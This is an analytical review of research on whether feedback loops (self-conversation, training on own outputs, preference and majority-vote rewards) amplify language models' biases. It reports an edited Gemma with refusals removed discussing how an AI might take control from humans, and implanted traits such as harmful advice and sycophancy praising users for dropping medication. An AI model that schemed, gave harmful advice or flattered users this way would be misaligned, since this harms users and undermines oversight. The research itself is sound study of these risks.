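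The models' actual answers don't have this problem, and they show uneven correction. Llama 3 first labelled some descriptions as contradicting expectations. It then switched to "cannot be evaluated" for 86.5% of those with the word "heterosexual" but only 48.1% of those with "homosexual". Answers for both groups moved toward neutral, so neither leaning was amplified, but the model's treatment of the two groups became less equal.

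### When the critic misreads the text

A standard only helps if the model can tell whether its text meets it. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested this with opinions in *Stance Drift*. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and had it argue for one of five assigned stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", in up to 100 words. They then showed only the proposition and the argument to a fresh call of the same model and asked it which stance the argument took. They did this 100 times for each stance on 112 propositions.

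The "reflection" condition adds one sentence to each prompt. The writer has to compare its draft with the assigned stance and revise it if they don't match, and the reader has to check its choice against the argument in the same way. Both do this in a single pass, so the condition is closer to a self-check than to a multi-round loop.

The paper defines polarization as a mild stance becoming extreme on the same side, and moderation as an extreme stance becoming mild. For GPT-4o-mini, reflection lowered polarization from 0.246 to 0.204 and raised moderation from 0.022 to 0.032. For GPT-5.4, it lowered polarization from 0.328 to 0.283, while moderation stayed at 0.002. These figures are averages over all five stances, although only the two mild stances can polarize and only the two extreme ones can moderate. The table instead gives each rate as a share of the stances that could change in that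 way.

| Model and prompt | Mild stances that came back extreme | Extreme stances that came back mild |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary prompt | 62% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reflection | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 82% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4, reflection | 71% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reflection as an impartial reviewer | 60% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4, the same with medium reasoning effort | 30% | 5% |

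Reflection reduced polarization in both models, but not always by restoring the right stance. When GPT-5.4 had to agree mildly, strong agreement fell from 78% to 57% of results. Mild agreement rose only from 15% to 24%, while disagreement, a worse error than strong agreement, rose from 8% to 19% and accounted for more than half of the apparent improvement.

Letting GPT-5.4 reason before it answered produced the biggest gain. This may be because the reflection prompt tells the model to output only the finished argument, so a model that doesn't reason first has no written draft to check.

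The researchers also had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether we should abandon AI. Twenty of these were meant to disagree mildly. Most of the human readers found all twenty mild, but GPT-5.4 classified them all as strong disagreement. On this topic, at least, the text was as mild as intended, and the exaggeration came from the model's reading of it.

If a program repeatedly used the stance the model had read as the starting point for a new round of writing, opinions would probably accumulate at the extremes. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 preserved extreme stances at least 98% of the time and mild ones only about one time in seven. *Stance Drift* didn't run such a chain, and it assigned the stances rather than measuring the model's own. It therefore shows that a model can exaggerate an assigned opinion, but not whether it exaggerates its own disposition.

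### A model in conversation with itself

A text loop can also run without a task, as when a program passes replies between two copies of a model, presenting each reply as a user's message. Unlike the group discussions in the previous section, these conversations often have no question to settle and no assigned opinions, so the model's own tendencies have more influence.

The best-known case is in the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Two copies of the model talking to each other would start with philosophy, move on to thanking each other, and end in spiritual language, symbols and almost empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process keeps ending up in. Ko and Geiping's summary of the finding says this happened in upward of 90% of conversations. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's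 Kyle Fish says he had expected it to take a fair amount more steering to reach this state.

*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a 2025 essay by Scott Alexander, explains this as the amplification of a small leaning toward talk of consciousness and bliss. The leaning is too slight to notice in an ordinary reply, but it compounds as each copy of Claude builds on what the other has written. The arithmetic is plausible, since a quality of the text that grows by a tenth with every turn will be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns.

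The sign test doesn't fit this case well, though. If spiritual talk takes up 1% of a model's ordinary replies, the model does not lean toward it in any usual sense, and a rise to 90% crosses the neutral point of 50% rather than moving away from it. Alexander's claim makes more sense as a comparison among many topics, in which the loop amplifies whichever was slightly more common at the start. One could test this by counting the topics in a model's first replies and checking whether the counts predict which topics its conversations end on.

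A forum comment titled *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* proposes that with each turn, the conversation becomes more about itself, and the speakers become more confident and contradict each other less. They end up with statements like "everything is one" because these are hard to dispute. This explanation doesn't require any spiritual leaning, so if it were complete, other agreeable models should finish in much the same place.

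Different models drift toward different topics when they talk to copies of themselves. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 drifted toward engineering and spent their conversation refining a template for a "Growth Contract" that neither could fill in. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests of Claude models, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%), and for Opus 4.6 it was performativity (about 46%). The Opus 4 figure is much lower than the 90% in the system card, but the two may measure different things, since a conversation can include philosophy and gratitude without either being its main topic.

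These end states depend on the model, which is consistent with amplification but doesn't establish it. A loop amplifies only if different starting dispositions lead to different end states, each more extreme than the disposition it started from. If they all lead to the same end state, the change is drift, as when agents in a group discussion moved back toward the model's usual answer.

In their own experiment, Ko and Geiping varied how conversations between copies of the same model started. The copies discussed 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns, and the researchers converted every reply into a list of numbers that captures its content and style. After they removed the effect of the topic, each model's final replies formed a separate cluster. This happened whether the two copies argued opposite sides or simply discussed the topic, and repeated runs of the same model ended in similar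 regions.

Ko and Geiping also had the models answer a questionnaire on the topic after each turn, using a scale from 1 to 5. When the models had no assigned sides, each settled at its own level, with Grok 4.1 staying on the supportive side and Claude Haiku staying below the midpoint of 3. Ko and Geiping found that the models did not amplify their initial tendencies into increasingly extreme positions.

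Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes reached the bliss state even in tests that gave it a specific task or role, including harmful ones. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. Some conversations that began with a harmful task or role therefore ended in the same state as open-ended ones.

The other comes from an independent experimenter, who compared Google's Gemma 4 with a copy whose weights somebody had edited to remove its refusals. Two copies of the ordinary model talked to each other for up to 50 turns, and so did two copies of the edited one. The two versions respond very differently to harmful requests, but when the opening message told them they were completely free to pursue whatever they wanted, both drifted into the same kind of loop of farewells and bliss. The conversations did differ in wording, and about 80% of the time a simple program could tell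 from the words which version had produced a transcript. Still, the model's willingness to refuse made little difference to where the conversations ended up.

The edit mattered when the opening message invited the models to scheme, deceive or do harm. The ordinary version soon raised safety concerns, while the edited version joined in and discussed how an AI might take control from humans. The different starting dispositions led to different ends, as amplification requires. But the versions differed early on, and the experimenter did not measure whether the edited version became more harmful, or the ordinary version more cautious, as the conversation continued. The initial difference could therefore have persisted without growing. The edit may also have changed more than the refusals, so a cleaner test would compare several models with different refusal rates and score every turn.

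## Copying one's own outputs compared with preferring them

In an imitation loop, each model trains on its predecessor's outputs, so any change persists after the conversation ends and affects every later user. Whether the models become more extreme depends on how closely each one copies its predecessor.

### Why an exact copy doesn't amplify

Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 30% of its replies. The developer samples 1,000 replies, of which about 300 are flattering, and trains the next model until its rate of flattery matches the sample's. The next model will also flatter about 30% of the time. The procedure works the same way whether the original rate is high or low, so it doesn't push the rate in either direction.

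The only movement comes from chance. If one sample happens to contain 312 flattering replies, the next model starts from 31.2%. When a behaviour starts at a rate p and each round uses n samples, the variance of its rate after t rounds is

p(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − 1/n)^t]

The typical deviation after ten rounds is about 5 percentage points with 1,000 samples per round, and about 25 points with 30. If the loop runs long enough, flattery will either disappear or appear in every output, because a behaviour missing from one round's samples can't return in the next round.

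This can easily be mistaken for amplification. If flattery starts at 30%, it has a 70% chance of ending at 0% and a 30% chance of ending at 100%, so the average over many runs is still 30%. But a researcher who ran the loop only once would probably see flattery disappear, and with a neutral point of 50%, that run would pass the sign test.

Real loops differ from exact copying in several ways. The table shows the rate of flattery after five rounds, ignoring chance and treating each reply as a single choice to flatter or not.

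| How the developer makes the next model | Starting from 30% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Copies random samples exactly | 30% | 70% |
| Copies only the likeliest reply | 0% | 100% |
| Copies samples drawn at a temperature of 0.8 | 7% | 93% |
| Filters the samples, keeping flattering ones 1.5 times as often as others | 76% | 95% |
| Restarts from an original model that flatters 5% of the time, and closes only 80% of the gap to the samples | 13% | 26% |

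Copying the most likely reply and lowering the temperature both push the two models apart, which is amplification. A temperature of T raises the odds of each choice to the power 1/T. The filter pushes both models toward flattery, which is drift, and the direction of the drift depends on what the filter selects for. Incomplete copying causes decay toward the original model.

### Sampling compared with picking the favourite

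Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate the difference with photographs of female healthcare workers that give no clue whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. Two-thirds of the labels in the training data are "nurse". A program that always gives the most likely label will call everyone in the new photographs a nurse. If there are as many new photographs as old ones, the share of "nurse" labels in the data rises from 67% to 83%. A program that labels a random two-thirds of the new photographs "nurse" leaves the share at 67%. But it is right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the first program, so a developer who cares about accuracy has a reason to choose the one that amplifies the imbalance.

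Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *uniformly faithful* if the bias in a model's outputs stays within a margin δ of the bias in its training data. They consider a dataset that grows each round by m examples with human labels and k with the model's labels, and they prove that the model's bias never departs from that of the human data by more than

δ × (m + k) / m

If the model's long-run departure from the human labels is D, and the model supplies a share k/(m + k) of the new labels, the data eventually depart from the human labels by D × k/(m + k). Training adds at most δ to that, so D can be at most δ + D × k/(m + k), which rearranges to the bound D ≤ δ(m + k)/m. If the model supplies 80% of the new labels, the bound is 5δ. In a pure imitation loop the model supplies all of them, so m is zero, there is no bound, and even a small copying error could keep adding up.

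One of their tests of the bound used an image model that labels what people are doing and whether they are male or female. For activities such as cooking, where women are in the majority, 70% of the human labels were female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels. On activities where men were in the majority, predictions became more male, so the same loop pushed in both directions, as amplification requires. But for the majority-female activities, 20 of the 27 points of increase came from ordinary training on human labels, before any feedback.

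In another test, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, completed sentences, and some of its completions were toxic. Each round added 4,000 of the model's completions and 1,000 human ones to its training data. When GPT-2 sampled words nearly in proportion to their probabilities, 14.5% of its completions were toxic both at the start and after the last round. When it used beam search, which looks for the most probable overall completion, toxicity fell to 11.5%. Toxic completions were in the minority, so favouring the most probable completions made them rarer, and in this case amplification made the model safer.

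Beam search also made the text more repetitive. The average number of quotation marks per completion, a rough sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7, while under sampling it rose from 0.4 to 0.6. Taori and Hashimoto mostly prevented this by training the beam-search model five times longer, until it nearly memorized its data and behaved more like a sampler, but the text became less coherent.

### A theorem on which biases grow

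Psychologists use *iterated learning* to study how languages and beliefs change as people pass them on. Each person learns from the previous person's examples, then produces examples for the next. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this framework to language models and proves that biases grow under certain conditions.

In their version, every learner starts with the same *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible rules behind the examples. After seeing its predecessor's examples, a learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks the most probable rule and uses it to generate new examples. According to the theorem, after enough generations the learners settle on one rule, which is a peak of the prior. If a filter excludes some rules, the learners settle on a peak among those that remain.

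The assumption that learners pick the most probable rule matters a great deal. Suppose a chatbot could follow one of two rules, "flatter 80% of the time" or "flatter 20% of the time", and the prior gives the first a probability of 60%. Each learner sees two replies from its predecessor. It picks the first rule if both replies are flattering and the second if both are plain. If it sees one of each, which is equally likely under either rule, it picks the first because that rule has the higher prior probability.

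A learner whose predecessor followed the flattering rule switches to the plain rule only after seeing two plain replies, which happens 4% of the time. A learner whose predecessor followed the plain rule switches to the flattering rule 36% of the time. In the long run, the chain therefore follows the flattering rule 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04) = 90% of the time, although the prior gave it only 60%. (It never settles completely, as it does in the theorem, because two replies are sometimes misleading.)

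Suppose instead that each learner picks a rule at random, in proportion to its updated probabilities. Chazelle and Wang (2016) note in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that such a chain acts as a Gibbs sampler, a standard procedure for drawing samples from a probability distribution. In the long run, the chain follows the flattering rule 60% of the time, matching the rule's prior probability. The starting examples no longer affect the chain, but it hasn't become more extreme than the prior. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites a similar 2007 result by Griffiths and Kalish, that what learners pass on comes to reflect their own priors.

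In both versions, the prior determines where the chain ends up, and the first examples stop mattering. This is closer to drift than to amplification.

Ren and colleagues had models invent acronyms in chains, where each generation's prompt included the previous one's examples. Models prefer acronyms that are common words, and all of the chains moved toward common words, although most had started with a clear majority of uncommon ones. Each chain started with 20 examples, of which between 2 and 10 were common words. The share of common words rose from 10% to 44% when the chain started with 2, from 20% to 94% when it started with 4, and from 50% to 96% when it started with 10. When the researchers passed on only the uncommon words, the final shares of common words were between 22% and 50%.

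The model's weights stayed fixed in that experiment, so it was a text loop. The researchers also ran a loop with training, in which Llama-2-7B wrote several answers to each prompt and another model ranked them by helpfulness. The answers got longer with each round, and telling the ranking model to prefer concise ones slowed the growth. This is weaker evidence about self-feedback, because a different model did the ranking and may have favored long answers.

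### Political bias in GPT-2

The best-known evidence that copying amplifies a bias comes from *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote continuations of passages from the same articles, and they trained the next model on those continuations. They repeated this for ten generations, using a separate classifier to judge each article's politics.

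Before this training, the classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. It then rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation and levelled off. The centrist share meanwhile stayed near 35%, so the right-leaning share grew because the left-leaning share shrank.

But to make the experiment reproducible, the researchers had GPT-2 always choose the most likely next word or fragment, so these models didn't copy samples. This is the method cautioned against in the nurse example. By the tenth generation the text was largely incoherent. The classifier was trained on human journalism, so its classifications of repetitive fragments are less reliable.

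When 10% of each round's training articles were real, the right-leaning share was only 42% in the tenth generation. In a second experiment, the researchers started from centrist articles only, and the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even with real articles mixed in. They conclude that real data don't always prevent amplification. But the real articles in this experiment were all centrist, so training on them would have pushed the centrist share toward 100% even without amplification.

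Wang, Wu and colleagues also argue that bias amplification and the decline in text quality have different causes, because they involve mostly different neurons. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weight changes that correlated with changes in bias, 1,033 had weight changes that correlated with changes in quality, and 389 were in both groups. Chance alone would put about 364 neurons in both groups, so the overlap gives no sign of a shared cause, but it also doesn't show that the two processes tend to involve different neurons.

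*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures the gap between men and women in how well a model identifies their occupations from biographies. As a control, it includes models trained repeatedly on human text, and their gap stayed roughly between 11 and 13. The gap reached between about 14 and 20 in models trained on synthetic text, depending on the method, so repeated training alone can't explain the growth.

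### Implanted traits mostly persist or fade

Roe and colleagues' *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, the source of the 15-point rule, is the broadest test of imitation loops so far. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They implanted seven traits, one at a time:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- misalignment, in the form of harmful advice
- hopelessness
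- superstitious belief in luck
- sycophancy
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA
- misanthropy

The researchers implanted each trait by fine-tuning an initial model on a small set of examples. They then had the resulting model answer ordinary requests for advice and trained a fresh copy of the initial model on those answers. Each copy produced the training data for the next. Because every round restarted from the initial model, only the text carried the trait forward. A second version used free-form documents instead of chat answers.

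Amplification was rare. Roe and colleagues ran 270 trials with documents on four models and found it in 12, including 5 for bliss, 5 for NVIDIA and 2 for misalignment. In the main misalignment example, misalignment grew when each round used 30 documents but held steady or faded with 50. With chat answers, belief in luck grew when the researchers implanted 24 examples but fell almost to zero when they implanted 26. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed about level, and in one set of runs it persisted for 20 rounds without growing.

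Chance could produce some of these cases. Suppose each document either shows the trait or doesn't, and an exact copier starts with the trait in 40% of its documents. With 30 documents per round, sampling noise alone would raise the rate by at least 15 percentage points by the fourth round in roughly one run in five. With 1,000 documents per round, a rise that large would almost never happen. Real scores are graded rather than all-or-nothing, so the noise is probably smaller, but it should shrink with larger samples in the same way.

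Roe and colleagues reran the amplifying cases and similar settings with new random seeds to check how repeatable the chat results were. When they kept the same implanted model and redid only the later rounds, 43 of 170 runs amplified, compared with only 1 of 170 when they also redid the implanting.

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 successes and grew in 60% of its reruns, which is hard to attribute to luck. The other traits grew in 7 of 110 reruns. The figure of 1 in 170 probably makes amplification look more fragile than it is. Going from 14 to 16 examples of hopelessness was enough to turn a barely hopeless model into a clearly hopeless one, so implanting often failed with new random seeds, and those runs had hardly any trait to amplify.

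When a trait did grow, the text usually deteriorated. Besides the model that answered in lucky emojis, some hopeless models apologized over and over or repeated a single word. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, since nobody would deploy such a model. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because the sycophantic models became formulaic but stayed fluent, and they praised users for plans such as stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

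### Whether the theorem and the experiment conflict

These results don't contradict Ren and colleagues' theorem that biases must grow, because the theorem is about biases in the prior, which every generation shares. In Roe and colleagues' experiment, the nearest thing to a prior is the initial model, which didn't have the implanted trait; the trait existed only in the examples. The theorem therefore predicts that the trait should fade as the initial model's ordinary habits return, and it often did.

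The effect of sample size also fits this account. More examples give the learner stronger evidence to weigh against its prior, so an implanted trait should last longer. Chazelle and Wang proved that a chain can preserve what it started with if each generation trains on slightly more data than the last. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) argues that giving each generation 50,000 passages from the last slows the growth of a model's own biases without stopping it.

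The GPT-2 result fits for another reason, which is that the experiment met both of the conditions that favour the growth of a bias. GPT-2 leaned away from the left before the loop began, so the bias was in the prior, and the researchers' method always chose the most probable continuation.

The theorem doesn't explain why hopelessness grew so often, since the initial models had almost none of it. It may have grown because despairing text is repetitive, and models easily fall into repetition when they train on their own output. In that case, the loop would be amplifying the models' existing tendency to repeat themselves, and hopelessness would increase as a side effect.

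### Preferring the newest answers

Roe and colleagues did get reliable amplification when they replaced copying with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). In DPO, the developer supplies pairs of answers to the same prompt and marks which one is preferred. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. The researchers meant this to imitate users who consistently prefer the newest version. Each round continued from the latest model's weights instead of restarting. Belief in luck and bliss grew strongly under this procedure, reaching an extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all.

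To see why this compounds, suppose the initial model scores 20 on a trait, the implanted model scores 30, and each round of training moves a model's score by half the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

| Procedure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, keeping the weights | 30 | 35 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Preference training, restarting from the initial model | 30 | 25 | 22.5 | 21.3 |
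| Copying its own samples, keeping the weights | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the model keeps its weights between rounds, the shifts add up, and the widening gap makes each shift larger than the last. If it restarts from 20 each round, closing half of a 10-point gap takes it only to 25. Copying its own samples does not shift the model, because there is no gap between the model and those samples.

The experimental results roughly fit this pattern. When Roe and colleagues restarted from the initial model in each round of preference training, the traits mostly persisted or faded. The one exception combined a constant learning rate (how much each example changes the weights) with a large dataset, and even then the traits stopped growing after the second round. When they carried the weights over between rounds but went back to training the model to copy documents, they found no significant amplification.

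Amplification also appeared when the rejected answers came from the model of two rounds earlier instead of the initial one. The answers in each pair then differ only slightly, but the difference still points away from the earlier model. Unlike the majority-vote reward, which favours the most common answer, this rule favours the newest model's answers, so it should strengthen any difference between the latest model and its reference, good or bad. A model that had just become slightly more honest might become more honest still. Roe and colleagues didn't test this, because they implanted mostly undesirable traits.

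The text degraded less than it did with copying. In most runs where belief in luck grew, the judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high and the model's vocabulary became more varied, although sentences got much shorter. This procedure is more dangerous because a developer who checks only whether the model still writes sensibly could miss the change in belief.

### Loops that include users

Users can also affect what a model learns by deciding whether to keep using it. If a model serves one group better, that group may send more prompts and so supply more of the next round's training data. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. Their models wrote continuations of news articles. Over three rounds, the share of prompts taken from left-leaning articles fell from 40% to 22%, as if left-leaning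 readers were leaving.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's continuations leaned right in tests on a balanced set of articles. The control runs used human text instead of the model's but changed the mix of articles in the same way.

| Training between rounds | Before | After three rounds on the model's own text | After three rounds on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights | 55.9% | 71.4% | 59.8% |
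| Restarting from the base model | 55.9% | 64.9% | 60.9% |

The changing mix of readers explains about 4 or 5 points of growth. Training on the model's own text adds almost 12 more points if the weights are kept, but only about 4 if they are reset. Keeping the weights also made the effect larger in Roe and colleagues' preference experiments, but here the effect grew even without preference training.

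The model sampled its training text at a temperature of 1, so an explicit rule of picking the most likely word can't explain the growth, though it might for GPT-2. Imperfect copying may explain part of the growth. The measurement may also contribute, because Wang, Cai and colleagues tested their models by having them always choose the most likely continuation. If the probability of a right-leaning continuation rises from 49% to 51%, this test can register a complete change of sides. Testing with random sampling would have shown how much of the growth users would see.

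A stronger initial leaning didn't grow more. In runs with Llama 2 and no simulated change in readership, the right-leaning share rose from 58% to 71%, but when the researchers started with more lopsided data, it rose only from 64% to 67%. The loop also reduced one kind of bias in models trained on mathematics problems. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems narrowed, but mainly because the models got worse overall.

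Preference training doesn't amplify every leaning. It didn't amplify the political bias in this setting, where the right-leaning share went from 63.1% to 61.3% with the weights carried over. The effect depends largely on how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones, and Roe and colleagues chose pairs that differed in the implanted trait.

### How far the results extend

Roe and colleagues trained on at most about a thousand examples per round, while a company might use millions. They used single questions rather than long conversations, tested each trait with only 12 prompts, and relied on one small model to score the answers. All their models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In their experiments, larger samples made traits steadier. This suggests that chance would matter less at a company's scale, but a small systematic push would still add up.

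The bigger limitation for the question of prior dispositions is that the traits were implanted. Restarting from the initial model counters an implanted trait because the initial weights don't contain it. A native tendency to flatter users or refuse requests is already in those weights, so every restart would bring it back. Restarts might therefore do little against a model's original dispositions, even though they limited the traits Roe and colleagues implanted.

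## Rewarding the answer the model gives most often

Unlike exact copying, which leaves a model's dispositions unchanged, a majority-vote reward favours the answer the model already gives most often. It should therefore be the clearest case of amplification, and simple algebra shows this amplification for one prompt with two possible answers. Real training runs are more complicated because models can give more than two answers, and training on one prompt changes the answers to others because all prompts share the same weights.

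### One training step

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, a way to improve a model on mathematics problems without an answer key. In each step, the model writes 64 answers to a prompt, and a program extracts a short label from each one, such as the final number. The program keeps 32 of the answers for training and rewards those with the most frequent label. The next time the prompt comes up, the updated model writes new answers, and the program again finds the most frequent label.

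The update uses GRPO, which compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 20 of the 32 answers refuse and 12 comply, refusal wins the vote, so each refusal scores +0.77 and each compliant answer scores −1.29.

Rewarding the most common answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition math problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model had trained on the same problems without their answers. On graduate-level science questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

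### Why one half is an unstable balance point

Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt with probability p and complies with probability 1 − p. We want to know how a training step changes the log-odds of refusing, log(p/(1 − p)).

Each sampled answer pushes the log-odds by its score times its sensitivity, the rate at which the answer's log-probability changes as the log-odds rise. The sensitivity is 1 − p for a refusal and −p for a compliant answer. To keep the algebra short, the score here is the reward minus the average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

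If refusal wins the vote, the average reward is p, so a refusal scores 1 − p and a compliant answer scores −p. Weighting each kind of answer by its probability gives an expected push of

p × (1 − p) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−p) × (−p) = p(1 − p)

If compliance wins, every score changes sign and the push is −p(1 − p). Now let m be the chance that refusal wins. The expected push is

m × p(1 − p) − (1 − m) × p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)(2m − 1)

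This treats the result of the vote as independent of any single answer, which is nearly true when there are many votes. The table uses 65 votes to avoid ties.

| Probability of refusing | Chance that refusal wins | Expected push on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.1% | −0.21 |
| 40% | 5% | −0.22 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 95% | +0.22 |
| 70% | over 99.9% | +0.21 |
| 90% | almost 100% | +0.09 |
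| 99% | almost 100% | +0.01 |

When a model refuses 50% of the time, the expected push is zero, but the model won't stay there for long. If refusal wins one vote by chance, it becomes slightly more probable and so more likely to win the next. The push fades near 0% and 100% because the answers are almost unanimous. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the push but not its direction.

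In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for GRPO's version, with any odd number of votes of three or more. They consider the average update on one prompt with two possible answers, and show that the probability of whichever answer starts above one half goes to 1, while the other's goes to 0.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar equation for graders that make mistakes. In their analysis, whether training moves the model toward good or bad answers depends only on whether the grader rewards good answers more often than bad ones. For a majority vote over good and bad answers, the reward rate for good answers minus the rate for bad ones is 2m − 1. When they trained a small Qwen model on programming tasks with artificial grading errors, its accuracy rose when this difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

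Luck matters only near the balance point. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper limit on the chance that a vote over N samples misses the answer the model really favours:

exp(−2N × (p − ½)²)

With 64 votes, the formula gives about 0.28 at p = 0.6 and 0.006 at p = 0.7. It strictly applies only to two possible answers and an odd number of votes, and it can far exceed the true figure, which is about 0.05 at p = 0.6. If a model refuses a prompt 70% of the time, the majority vote will therefore almost never favor compliance. A model that starts close to 50% could *lock in* on either answer, meaning that it ends up giving that answer almost always and further training no longer changes it. Hwang and colleagues describe this as a race between the leading answers and propose a law for predicting the lock-in.

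### Self-improvement as sharpening

A model can improve at mathematics when it is rewarded for giving its most common answer, even though this adds no information about which answers are right. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as *sharpening*, any process that shifts a model toward the responses it is most certain of. The response a model is most certain of may be better than its typical one but hard to find, because finding the most probable response can be intractable even though computing the probability of a given response is easy.

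They tested this without training, on seven models and six tasks. They sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. This often beat the usual shortcut of choosing the most likely word at each step.

One of their training methods rewards each response with its own log-probability under the original model, and charges a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from that model. The ideal result is a model whose probabilities are proportional to

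(original probability)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, this squares the probabilities and renormalizes them. If there are only two responses, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31. The log-odds double, which amplifies whichever preference the model already had.

Majority voting is a cruder version. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a "hard sharpener" because it rewards only the most common answer, regardless of how common the others were. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) analyses a range of rewards derived from a model's own signals and concludes that they all converge toward sharpening what the model already prefers. Whether sharpening helps depends on whether the model's confidence matches its correctness.

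The effect of sharpening on safety also depends on what we count as one answer. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the time, always with the same sentence, and complies the other 70% of the time in thousands of different wordings. The refusal is its most likely single response, even though the model usually complies. Sharpening toward the most likely answer would make this model refuse more if each wording counts as a separate answer, but comply more if all the compliant responses count as one.

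### Wrong majorities

Majority voting rewards a model's most common answer whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's top answer to 1 even when that answer is wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), models at first improved about as much as they would have if trained with the true answers. Later they learned to give consistent answers instead of correct ones, and risked collapse.

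The majority answer is wrong more often on hard problems, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026). Rewarding the majority answer can improve a model much less than rewarding the true one. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 mathematics problems. Majority-vote rewards raised its average score on six tests from 38.0% to 42.2%, while rewards based on the true answers raised it to 51.4%. The right answer was often among the 64 samples but lost the vote, and small majorities were especially unreliable.

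On a question with many possible answers, the winner doesn't need a majority at all. If 8 of 64 answers agree and the other 56 are scattered, the 8 win. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that GRPO makes this worse. If the winners are a share f of the group, each of them scores

√((1 − f)/f)

Each winning answer's push is 2.6 when that answer has one-eighth of the votes, but only 0.33 when it has nine-tenths, so weaker agreement produces a stronger push. Yan and colleagues' method gives a positive reward only when the top answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalizes answers that are both rare and uncertain. With 32 votes per problem, a small Qwen model trained this way got 8.4% of the AIME 2025 problems right, compared with 2.6% under ordinary majority voting.

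Other remedies add an outside check. Liao and colleagues run code to check each solution and give the verified ones extra votes, which raised one model's AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 20.8%. Yang and colleagues reward each model for matching the majority answer of a different model. In their example, model A is right 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 20% of the time on the rest, while model B has the opposite strengths, so both average 55%. Each model ends at 50% if it trains on its own votes, because it learns to always give a wrong answer on its weak half. Both should reach 100% if they train on each other's votes, because their chances of being right add up to more than 1 on every prompt. The gain was smaller in practice. A Qwen and a Llama model trained this way finished about 22 points higher on a standard mathematics test than when each learned from its own votes and collapsed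 late in training.

### How votes on one prompt affect the others

Zuo and colleagues found that training can raise a model's accuracy above that of its initial majority votes. In one of their runs, the share of problems on which the majority was right rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. This could not have happened if training had simply locked in the initial majority answer to each prompt.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches. Each update adds up the gradients from all the prompts in a batch and applies the sum to the same weights. With 64 to 128 prompts per batch, a prompt's own votes accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Wrong votes mostly cancelled out because the errors on different problems had little in common, while votes for right answers moved the weights in a shared direction.

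They also tracked 66 hard problems that the model didn't train on and whose majority answer was wrong at first. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right for 13 of them, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce.

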